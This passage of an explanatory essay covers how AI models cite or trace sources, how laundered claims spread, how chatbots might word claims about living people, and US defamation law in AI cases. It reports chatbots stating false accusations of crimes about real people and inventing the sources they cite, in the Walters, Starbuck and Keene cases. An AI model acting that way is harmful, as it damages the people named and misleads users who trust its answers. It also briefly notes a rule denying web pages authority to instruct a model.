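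Real text is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia, other web pages, scientific papers and some newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers. When they only added the title to each chunk of text, 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct for questions about the papers and for questions about the invented documents. They then generated practice questions and answers that linked facts to titles, producing about seven times as much text as the original documents. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for the papers and 24.4% for the invented documents.

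Recognising a document was much easier for the model than citing it. When trained only on the invented documents, it named the right title for 95% of full texts, but for only 54% of questions when it had just the question and its own answer.

Both experiments largely avoid the problem of copies. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in exactly one document, and Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates before training. If 200 pages contain the story about Marrowby and the ferry, any of them would support a citation, and neither method teaches the model which page came first.

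### Should models cite their training data?

In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argue that language models should cite their sources. We expect students and journalists to do so, and a reader who can see the supporting text can check it quickly. Their proposal requires the cited text to support the answer, but not to have caused it.

The case is strongest for inventions and mix-ups, which a reader can catch by comparing the answer with the cited document. (In both experiments the software only let the trained models cite documents that existed, so an invention would still have come with a real title.)

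A laundered claim would pass this check. Shaier and colleagues would also check the quality of each source, but one of the six parts of that check is how often others have cited the source, which laundering increases. They also acknowledge that readers tend to trust a statement more when it has a citation and often don't check the citation.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. For the false claim about Joe Streater, a model trained this way would have cited the Wikipedia article where the error probably began. I would therefore treat a citation to training data as a starting point for tracing where a claim came from.

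### Matching the words of an answer

Models that never learned to cite can still have their answers traced if someone has the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. An index of the text in alphabetical order makes this fast, much as a dictionary does.
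2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer.

For most web pages in the collection, users can also see the original address, which helps them trace a claim. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

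The tool isn't designed to find a root source either. Suppose all 200 pages about the ferry share one sentence, and one of them is the original forum post. If ten pages are picked at random, there is a 5% chance that the post is among them. Even if it is, nothing would mark it as the oldest, because the ranking ignores dates. If the newsletter reworded the post and everyone else copied the newsletter, the search could miss the post.

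Rewording has caused this problem in computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables broke long matches into short fragments shared by many programs, and the true source no longer ranked first. A more basic obstacle is that most leading AI companies don't publish their training text.

### Estimating a document's influence

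Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from training. They can identify documents that share no wording with the answer. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so the method makes its estimates from the finished model.

As in training, a program works out which small changes to the weights would make the document more likely. It does the same for the answer, then compares the two sets of changes. In the version that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed, the estimate is

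influence = g(document) · g(answer)

Here g is the list of weight changes, compressed, corrected for weights that tend to change a lot anyway, and scaled to length 1. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A score near 1 means learning the document would make the answer more likely, and a score near 0 means it would make little difference.

Chang and colleagues applied this to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. To check the scores, they gave the model one extra training step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. Of the methods they compared, theirs was best at finding passages that had this effect, but a keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only strengthened general expectations, for example about common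 names or the kind of answer a question needs. A story about another pilot running aground could therefore score highly for a question about Marrowby.

The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, but it hasn't closed. *Under the Influence* (2026) finds that the top-scoring texts are relevant on average but don't always have the property the researchers were looking for. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which the estimates poorly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the texts.

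*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy lowers the performance of these methods, and even a perfect estimate of influence wouldn't trace a laundered claim to its source. If a developer removed the forum post from the training text, 199 other pages would still contain the story, and the model's answer would hardly change. Those pages exist because of the post, but the copying happened on the web before training began, and an influence score measures only what happened in training.

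### A record for each claim

The retrieval index is a better place to keep provenance because people can read and correct it without retraining the model. Most indexes store information about pages, but one page can contain claims from many sources, as the toaster inventor's biography did. Even a footnote doesn't show exactly which claims its source supports. Fetahu (2017), in *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases*, points out that Wikipedia's citations don't show how much of the preceding text they cover, and developed a program to estimate it.

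A record for the ferry story could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ran a ferry aground in 2009 |
| Subject | Ilse Marrowby, harbour pilot (not the dentist of the same name) |
| Root source | Post on a shipping forum, with a link to an archived copy |
| Date first seen | 14 March 2015 |
| Type of source | Anonymous, with no sign of direct knowledge |
| Number of copies | 199 pages found, including a shipping newsletter and a regional paper |
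| Number of independent roots | 1 |
| Subject's response | Denied it to the regional paper on 2 June 2021 |
| Later corrections | The paper added the denial on 9 June 2021; the newsletter is unchanged |

When someone asks about Marrowby, the system can give the model this record instead of ten passages that all tell the same story. The record includes both the claim and the denial, even though the denial appeared six years later and on only one of the pages.

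Experiments on conflicting sources suggest that stating a claim once, instead of repeating it for each source, makes a large difference. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts and found that they generally preferred a government source's table to a social media user's. When a second user's identical table was added, every model switched to the users' version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When the researchers instead showed the users' table once, with both names in its heading, the models stayed with the government and the average shift was only 6 points. Showing one user's table twice moved the models nearly as much as adding a second user did. The models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, so a current chatbot might do better.

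The main drawback is the time it takes. Ben Koo spent about two hours on one name, and at that rate a million claims would take more than a thousand people working for a year. Software could first group probable copies, and people could then concentrate on claims that might seriously harm someone.

The records would contain mistakes too. An older source may turn up after someone has filled in the "root source" field, and software might merge two different accidents or two witnesses' accounts of the same one. The field for the number of independent roots should accept "unknown", since an unsupported "2" could do more harm than a blank. People will also find accusations in the database itself, so its operator would have to decide who may see it and when to delete an entry.

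Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, already keeps some of this information for each statement. Editors can attach references to a statement and rank it as preferred, normal or deprecated. The deprecated rank is for statements that editors know to be wrong. They can keep a false date of birth with its source and the reason for rejecting it, which helps stop another editor from adding it again in good faith. Three references for a statement may still all trace back to one source, and the references alone don't show whether one was copied from another.

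### Weighting sources by reliability

A search system can also give more weight to sources with a good record. For example, it might multiply a page's relevance by its publisher's estimated reliability. The forum post, with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.2, would score 0.18. The regional paper's version, with a relevance of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9, would score 0.72. The system would rank the paper's version first and give it four times the weight, although the paper had no information that the forum user lacked.

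Weighting by publisher therefore gives laundered claims too much weight. The system should use the root source's reliability, 0.2, for both pages, or a higher value if the paper did some checking of its own. It can do this only if it has something like the claim record to trace where the story came from.

A single score for each publisher is also too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a test called Learn2Discern, which paired altered answers with real news outlets that others had already rated for reliability. The paper identifies a central weakness of such ratings, which is that credibility varies from claim to claim. A shipping newsletter, for example, may be excellent on harbour fees but careless about gossip. The test also distinguished models that misjudge a source from models that judge it correctly but then ignore that judgment. Better ratings would help only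 the models that misjudge the source.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models which read both images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that someone could exploit this to launder content. A false claim could gain credibility from a familiar name attached to it. The study covered only eight outlets, mostly in English.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, telling a model to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with an instruction about credibility worked better. In one small model, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. The researchers note that removing duplicates would have worked in their artificial setting, but on real data it would be hard and not always right.

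### Is a displayed citation enough?

A chatbot's links let readers judge its sources, but a record of where its claims come from is still necessary because a link may not support the sentence it accompanies. Wikipedia has the same problem despite its many volunteers, and researchers have built tools to help.

SIDE, a program trained on the references in Wikipedia's best articles, flags citations that probably don't support the text and searches the web for better ones. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, people preferred SIDE's suggestion to the existing reference 70% of the time for the 10% of citations it rated least likely to be verifiable. The same article also reports a result from Aleksandra Urman, a computational scientist at the University of Zurich: Wikipedia users who tried SIDE were twice as likely to prefer neither reference as to prefer its suggestion.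 Both results can be true if the 70% leaves out people who rejected both references. Either way, an editor would often still have to look for a source by hand.

SIDE could also make a laundered claim look stronger. If someone had run it on the false story of the toaster's inventor, it might well have replaced a weak reference with a newspaper or museum page that told the story clearly. Fetahu's earlier program has a similar weakness. It searches for a news article that supports the statement, has the statement as a central topic and comes from an authoritative outlet. An article that copied the statement from Wikipedia can meet all three conditions.

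So even an accurate link doesn't show the reader the most important fact about the ferry story, that every page telling it goes back to one anonymous post. Many of the Yuanbao answers that Zhao and colleagues examined had this kind of shared origin, which a reader could discover only by opening and tracing each link. A chatbot with access to the claim record could print "199 copies, 1 known source" beside the links.

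## Deciding what to say about a living person, and how to word it

A chatbot with access to a claim record can see that the story about Marrowby and the ferry has 199 copies and one anonymous source, but it still has to decide whether to state the story, attribute it, search for better evidence or leave it out. Wikipedia has detailed public rules for this choice, developed in response to one false biography.

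### Wikipedia's policy on living people

On 26 May 2005, an unregistered editor created a Wikipedia article that falsely described the American journalist John Seigenthaler as a former suspect in the Kennedy assassinations. The editor hedged the claim by adding that nothing was ever proven. Three days later, according to Seigenthaler, a volunteer edited the article but corrected only a misspelling of "early". The false text stayed up for about four months, until a friend alerted Seigenthaler, and copies on two other reference sites lasted several weeks longer. The editor later admitted writing it as a joke for a colleague.

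That December Wikipedia adopted a separate policy for living people, called "Biographies of living persons". Under the May 2024 version, editors must remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without waiting for discussion, if it has no source or a poor one, whether the material is flattering or damaging. Anyone who wants to add or restore it must supply the evidence. Readers' comments never count as sources, and blogs and social media posts count only if the subject wrote them.

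Even for a public figure, editors must leave an allegation out unless they can find several reliable third-party sources for it. The policy gives the example of a politician who denies having had an affair. If several major newspapers publish the allegation and it becomes a public scandal, the biography should report the allegation and the denial, without stating that the affair happened.

The rules are stricter for people who are not well known. Editors should include only what is relevant to the reason the person is notable. They must also "seriously consider" leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime, unless a court has convicted them. Even a well-sourced report of an arrest may therefore not belong in an article, though the rule does not ban it.

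The test for public figures requires several publications, but they may all rely on the same original source. The false claim about Joe Streater would have passed this test. The policy does warn editors about circular reporting, but the warning helps only editors who trace the claim to its source.

Editors may not rely on trial transcripts or other court records for claims about a living person, although they can sometimes use them to supplement a good secondary source. A court file is usually better evidence than a newspaper's account of it, but the rule makes editors less likely to confuse two people with the same name. For example, a volunteer writing about Ilse Marrowby, a harbour pilot, might find a dentist of the same name in a court register.

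### Rules for reporters and for chatbots

Many newsrooms have some version of a two-source rule for sensitive claims. A reporter who hears an accusation from one person looks for a second person who learned of it separately, or for a document. The reporter knows who the informants are, can ask how they know, and can put the accusation to its subject before publishing. A chatbot usually has only the finished articles. If it treats two articles as two sources, it is applying a much weaker rule.

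After the Seigenthaler case, an editor at The New York Times told the paper's business staff not to use Wikipedia to check anything that goes into the newspaper. Following that instruction would prevent the second step in Munroe's comic, where a journalist copies a detail from the encyclopedia.

AI developers' published rules are more general. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, listed sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an example of a mistake the company's models might make (OpenAI, 2025). The suggested remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. The Model Spec also gave web pages no authority to instruct a model unless someone with that authority had delegated it. This protects against hidden commands, but a model can still take the ferry story from the forum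 post as fact.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would apply to a question that assumes Marrowby's accident happened. The version published on 29 October, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as covering what a model is uncertain about, and care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Marrowby's interests should therefore count even though only the user is in the conversation.

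*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the October version of the spec with the previous one. It finds that the rules users and developers can't override now put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Such exposure is a different problem from thin sourcing, since a false claim may have been public for years. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

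According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document sets out principles and rules of action. Under either approach, somebody still has to decide what being "honest" or "careful" requires when handling a single anonymous post.

### What attribution leaves in circulation

Wikipedia's advice about the politician relies on attribution, which may be less safe than it seems because the next writer still receives the whole claim, even though the first writer didn't vouch for it. Liu's experiment with recirculated articles measured what can happen then.

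Liu took twelve facts, ten from fact-checking datasets and two from NASA records, and changed one detail in each to make a false version. For example, one false version moved a NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston. Four recent models, one each from the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, wrote about each fact for five rounds, producing two articles per round. Liu told them to write a short article for a general audience based on the supplied material, but did not tell them to check it.

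Liu deliberately weighted the material towards the false version. Of the twelve items each writer received, six gave the false version, two gave the true one and two provided background. From the third round, the remaining two were the previous round's two articles in one condition and outside accounts, three-quarters of them false, in the other.

A language model then scored the articles. It checked whether each one contained the complete false claim and, separately, whether the article endorsed or explicitly rejected it. An article that reports "most community posts" placing the briefing in Houston contains the false claim but does neither. These were the results for the final round, with 96 articles in each condition:

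| The article... | Outside accounts | Earlier articles fed back | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Explicitly rejects it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| Adopts the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

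Feeding articles back made the false claims more common, though the articles seemed to become more cautious about endorsing them. Only the increase in false claims has an interval that excludes zero, so the fall in endorsement could be due to chance. A second scoring model found changes in the same directions. But six of the seven additional articles containing a false claim came from Kimi, so the increase may be mostly specific to that model.

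The gap between how many articles contain a claim and how many endorse it is much larger than either change. When Liu fed articles back, 92 of the 96 final articles contained the false claim, but only 14 endorsed it. About 60 repeated it without taking a position. The totals are high partly because the inputs were heavily weighted, so we can't use them to estimate how often a false claim survives on the open web.

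Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles. One edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and nothing else. Two models then wrote new articles from the edited and unedited versions. Across the twelve facts, the number of new articles that contained the false claim without rejecting it rose from 35 to 36 out of 48 in one run and stayed at 36 in the other. Fewer than half of the earlier articles were suitable for editing, which would have weakened any effect, and the other inputs still mentioned Houston. Leaving a detail out of one article probably does little when six other accounts supply it. It could do more for a claim that appears on only one or two pages, but Liu didn't test that.

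Liu suggests that a debunking article may need to repeat the exact claim, while a general summary can often mention a disagreement without the disputed detail. Wikipedia similarly suggests that editors who want to discuss an accusation before publishing it can link to the source and ask whether the article should cover its "serious allegations", without repeating the allegations on the discussion page.

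### Whether readers notice

Liu's experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether people notice a hedge or believe a claim less because of it. Liu cites psychological research in which repetition made claims seem more accurate, and other work on how false information affects reasoning even after a correction. Both give some reason to worry about repeating a claim, even with a hedge, but Liu leaves the effect of these articles on belief to future studies.

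The evidence about whether readers check citations is also thin. Search Engine Land's *How negative information spreads from Wikipedia into AI search* says roughly 40% of people don't fact-check AI search results, but it attributes the figure only to "some estimates", so no decision should rest on it. It's safer to assume the reader won't open the links, and to say in the answer itself when a source is weak.

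Any caveat should be in the same sentence as the claim, because search software may fetch the claim without a caveat that comes later. A short sentence that contains the claim, its source and the denial is harder to split up, although a model can still drop the source and the denial when it summarises.

### How much evidence a claim needs

The amount of evidence needed depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Suppose that stating a claim does an amount of good b if it is true and an amount of harm h if it is false. If p is the probability that it's true, stating it does more good than harm on average when

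p / (1 − p) > h / b

The left side is the odds that the claim is true, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. For a harmless detail, h and b might be about equal, so any probability over 50% would be enough. If wrongly calling a councillor bankrupt does 20 times as much harm as correctly reporting a bankruptcy does good, the odds must be better than 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. In the earlier example, the local newspaper's report brought the probability to only 9%, and even a report based on the court file brought it to 91%, which is still too low to state the claim as fact.

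Nobody can measure h and b precisely, but comparing them explains why the same newspaper article can be enough to say where someone works and too little to say that they stole from their employer. Attribution reduces h, since readers can see that the claim comes from one report, but doesn't eliminate it. In many jurisdictions, repeating a defamatory claim is itself grounds for a lawsuit.

In practice, a writer or a chatbot can work through five questions in this order:

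1. How harmful would the claim be if it were false? For a home town or a favourite instrument, one decent source is enough. An accusation of crime or dishonesty needs the remaining questions, and so does a claim about someone's health.
2. Is the person public, and does the claim concern their public role? If not, the default is to leave it out.
3. How many independent roots does it have, and how did each of them know? One root with direct knowledge can be worth more than several without it. If the answer is unclear but a search could settle it, search before answering.
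4. Has the person answered? A confirmation usually settles the matter. A denial doesn't, but it belongs next to the claim. Silence is very weak evidence, because the person may never have heard the question.
5. Did the user ask about this claim? If so, the answer has to deal with it, though it needn't add details that the user didn't mention.

Harm comes first because it determines how strong the evidence must be, and the user's request comes last, since asking about an accusation doesn't make it more likely to be true.

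### Four cases

A chatbot can state some claims about a living person that only one newspaper has reported. For example, a local newspaper reports that a councillor went bankrupt in 2012 and prints the court order, and the councillor confirms it. The claim is supported by a document and by the person who would know best, who had good reason to deny it.

> The councillor went bankrupt in 2012. A court order records the bankruptcy, and the councillor has confirmed it.

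Wikipedia's test for public figures would keep out a single-source claim until another reliable publication covered it. That makes some sense for an encyclopedia, which can wait, but a chatbot has to respond when a user asks.

Suppose a newspaper, the Courier, reports that a government minister accepted two undeclared flights from a contractor. Its reporter has seen invoices and spoken to an official, but the official may have supplied the invoices, so they count as one original source. The minister denies the story. The claim is damaging, but it concerns a public role and rests on more than rumour, so the chatbot should attribute it to the Courier.

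> The Courier reported in May that the minister took two undeclared flights from a contractor, which the minister denies. The report relies on one official and on invoices that may have come from the same person. I found no independent confirmation.

The third case needs more searching. A user wants to check the background of Ilse Marrowby, the harbour pilot, and the chatbot finds a report that a court fined an Ilse Marrowby for tax evasion. The report gives no occupation. Attribution would be no help here, because the report is accurate and the doubt is about whom it describes. The chatbot should look for an age, an address or a fuller account of the hearing. If it learns that the court fined the dentist, the fine has no place in an answer about the pilot. If it learns nothing more, it could write:

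> I found no court record that I can link to this Ilse Marrowby.

Mentioning a tax case "under the same name" would also be accurate, but it would encourage the user to suspect the pilot.

Finally, a user asks for a short biography of Marrowby. The ferry story could damage a pilot's career, Marrowby isn't a public figure, and the only root is an anonymous post with no sign of direct knowledge. Marrowby denies it and the user didn't ask about it. The biography should leave it out entirely, without a sentence about "unverified rumours". If the user asks directly whether Marrowby ran a ferry aground, leaving it out would look evasive, so the chatbot should answer the question:

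> I found no reliable evidence of that. The story goes back to one anonymous forum post, and Marrowby has denied it.

This doesn't repeat the date or any other detail from the post.

### Phrases that sound careful

Some common hedges make thin sourcing harder to see. "Reportedly" is fine as shorthand for a report that the writer goes on to describe, but on its own it makes one blog sound like the press. These phrases cause similar problems:

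| Phrase | What it can hide | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Reportedly" | The only source is one blog | "One anonymous blog post claims", or leave it out |
| "Several outlets report" | They all copied one newspaper | "The Courier reported, and other outlets repeated" |
| "Has faced accusations of" | Who made the accusation | "A former business partner accused" |
| "Has not denied" | Nobody may have asked | "Did not answer the Courier's questions", if true |
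| "Nothing was ever proven" | There may have been no investigation | "I found no record of an investigation" |
| "Unconfirmed" | Whether anyone tried to confirm it | "The police declined to comment", or whatever happened |
| "Controversial" | What happened and how it ended | "A rival complained in 2017, and the regulator dismissed it" |

The clearer wording is often longer, and sometimes the writer lacks the information to complete it. A writer who says a person "has faced accusations of" something but can't name the accuser should probably search further or drop the claim.

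Labels such as "controversial" can outlast the facts behind them. In Search Engine Land, Anthony Will, who runs a reputation-management company, describes a client whose Wikipedia page still listed plagiarism claims under "controversy" after the claims had been dismissed. He says AI search tools then repeated the label. Will doesn't name the client and makes a living from such cases, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons does address the risk in category names, which can't carry disclaimers. Editors may put a living person in the "Criminals" category only for a conviction that still stands and is relevant to the person's notability.

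### When caution protects the powerful

Strict sourcing rules can also suppress true reports. An investigation into a minister may begin with one official willing to talk, and others may be too frightened to confirm the story. A chatbot that leaves out every accusation with only one root source will omit some of the reporting voters most need. Requiring several publications doesn't solve this, because other publications can meet the requirement by rewriting the first story without checking it.

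People with money can also influence what the publications contain. Will advises clients who dislike their Wikipedia page to change the sources it cites by getting factual, positive coverage into respected outlets. The coverage may be accurate, but a harbour pilot probably couldn't afford the same service.

The inequality allows for some of this. A true report about a minister's conduct does more good than one about a private person's old mistake, so b is larger. A minister can also reply publicly and expect newspapers to print the reply, which may reduce h. If h is 3 times b instead of 20 times, a probability of just over 75% is enough to state the claim, and attributing it to its source can be reasonable at a lower probability.

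However, an accusation isn't more likely to be true because it concerns someone powerful. A report about a minister still needs an original source with direct knowledge or a document, and a general answer about the minister should still leave out an anonymous post that has neither.

Fame is also a poor measure of power. A landlord with 2,000 tenants may be unknown outside one town, and a rule that protects everyone who isn't famous would protect the landlord from a well-documented complaint. For the second question in the list, it is better to treat a claim about how someone uses power over others as part of their public role, even if few people have heard of them.

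## When a false AI answer is defamation in the United States

If a chatbot states a false claim about someone as fact, its developer may face a lawsuit for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages a person's reputation. Written defamation is called libel. Each US state has its own defamation law, but the Supreme Court has limited all of them to protect free speech.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

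The details vary, but a plaintiff, the person who sues, generally has to prove four things, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's overview:

1. The defendant communicated a statement to someone other than the plaintiff. Lawyers call this publication, and one reader is enough.
2. It was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff. "Marrowby ran a ferry aground" states a fact, while "Marrowby is a dreadful pilot" is probably an opinion.
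3. The defendant was at fault.
4. The statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

How much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require ill will. The Supreme Court introduced the rule in 1964, in New York Times v. Sullivan, after an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over an advertisement that contained errors. The Court feared that people would stop criticising officials if they could be ruined for making honest mistakes.

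A plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. If the statement concerns a matter of public interest, even a private plaintiff generally must prove actual malice to recover more than the losses they can show.

### Repeating someone else's claim

In American law, a person who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who first published it. Naming the source may help to show that the writer took care, but it is not a defence by itself. If a writer says "The Courier reported that the minister took two undeclared flights", a court will ask whether the minister took the flights, even if the Courier did report it.

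There are exceptions. States generally protect fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, such as a court judgment. Many also protect a newspaper that runs a story from a reputable news agency, as long as the paper has no reason to doubt the story and doesn't change its substance. This protection exists because a small paper can't send a reporter to check every story from another city.

The news agency defence protects the kind of copying that makes a single-source claim look well supported. News organisations that ran the AP story falsely linking Joe Streater to the Boston College scandal could reasonably have trusted the AP. A court would judge each organisation's care separately, and it might have found that all of them took enough care, although none had checked the claim.

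Under the repetition rule, someone who posts a chatbot's false answer online can also be liable for it. Quinn Emanuel suggests that fault may be easier to prove against such a user than against the developer. The prompts and answers would show what the user had read before posting.

### How thin sourcing affects fault

The leading case on weak sources is St. Amant v. Thompson, which the Supreme Court decided in 1968. A candidate for office in Louisiana had read a union member's false accusation against a deputy sheriff on television. The candidate had no other source and hadn't checked the accusation. The Court still found no actual malice, because failing to investigate isn't enough to show recklessness, which requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement.

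The Court then said a publisher probably couldn't convince a jury that it had acted in good faith if it made the story up, based it wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, or had obvious reasons to distrust its informant. The same is true if the story was so improbable that only a reckless person would spread it.

So relying on a single source isn't automatically a legal problem. The union member had given his name and sworn to his account, while nobody can assess an anonymous caller's honesty or how the caller got the information. An anonymous forum post is much more like the anonymous call.

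Circular reporting can help a defendant in an actual malice case. An editor who has seen a claim in ten newspapers may have no doubts about it, even if all ten copied one blog. Negligence is a stricter test for the defendant because it depends on what a reasonable publisher would have done, which might include finding out where the newspapers got the story.

These rules assume that somebody decided to publish, but no employee reads a chatbot's answer before it reaches the user, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model had doubts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out that the knowledge has to be the company's and not the AI's. More precisely, the plaintiff must show what the particular people responsible for the publication knew. In Sullivan, the newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this didn't prove the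 responsible staff knew of the errors.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, may prevent some of these lawsuits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a forum user posts a false story about Marrowby, Marrowby can sue the user but not the forum. Courts have generally held that the forum keeps this protection even after someone reports that the post is false.

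Section 230 doesn't protect a service for content it helped to create, and the law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its creator. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two White & Case lawyers, describes courts as distinguishing between hosting content and generating it, while Quinn Emanuel call the question unsettled.

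Liability may depend on the kind of error. When a model invents an accusation, nobody else provided it. When a chatbot quotes a forum post word for word, with a link, the developer can argue that it did little more than a search engine does. A laundered claim usually falls between these cases, because the forum user supplied the substance but the model worded it and left out how weak the source was. If the model drops "I heard this in a pub", a court might see that as ordinary shortening or as creating a new and more damaging statement.

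### Why OpenAI won the Walters case

Walters v. OpenAI was the first of these lawsuits to reach a full decision. In 2023 a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the answer was wrong.

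A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document, the lawsuit he asked about was newer than the model's training data, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.

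The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI had released a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this standard would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were, and that negligence law does not do this. The court found no actual malice either, because an expert for OpenAI described the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations and Walters called no one to dispute this. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

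Any one of these findings would have been enough for OpenAI to win, so the decision is a weaker precedent than the result suggests. A different plaintiff could bring an expert, show a loss and point to a reader who believed the answer. The post on Eric Goldman's blog also points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

### Two cases about ignored warnings

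Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 statements generated by Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025, many of them false accusations of serious crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss the case but didn't argue that any of the statements were true. Judge Meghan Adams denied the request on 24 July 2026.

The longest part of the ruling concerns what Google knew. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly to Google about its earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came only two days after the second letter, which left little time to fix anything, but the last came more than nine weeks later.

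A Google spokesman said the complaints mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the ruling as about Bard's statements. But the ruling makes clear that Starbuck isn't suing over those statements. They matter only as evidence that Google had earlier warnings.

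Starbuck also alleges that the AI tools invented the sources they cited. Adams notes that courts have accepted fabricated sources as evidence of actual malice. But those decisions concerned people, who know when they are making up a source. The ruling doesn't decide whether a source invented by a program is evidence of what Google's employees knew.

Two more of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot. It supposedly said that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately designed it to be biased. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the chatbot unreliable while relying on its statements. Adams accepted both allegations because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs to show only that the case is possible, not that it is probable. Chatbots don't normally have access to other people's conversations, so the number could easily be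 another invention, but Google's records should help to settle it.

The ruling therefore leaves most of the difficult questions open. It doesn't decide what the letters said, whether they reached the people responsible for the AI tools, who else saw the statements or what warnings those users saw. It also doesn't decide whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google accepted for this motion that it could. Google made three arguments, about publication, actual malice and damages, and didn't raise Section 230.

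Google has also said that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and that he hasn't named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. Starbuck's lawyer called this "victim blaming". If Google can show that only Starbuck's own leading questions produced the statements, it will have a strong argument that nobody else received them. But Starbuck alleges that two people, unnamed in the lawsuit, asked him about false statements they got from Google's AI.

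A weak case can survive a motion to dismiss. In the Walters case, the Gwinnett County Superior Court denied OpenAI's motion in January 2024 without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*), but OpenAI won the case 16 months later.

Keene v. Google, in a federal court in Illinois, also depends on warnings. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series Black Bird, alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. The series is about his time in prison with another man, so the AI Overview may have confused the two. The credit to Wikipedia made the claim look sourced, and readers would have had to open the article to find out that it wasn't.

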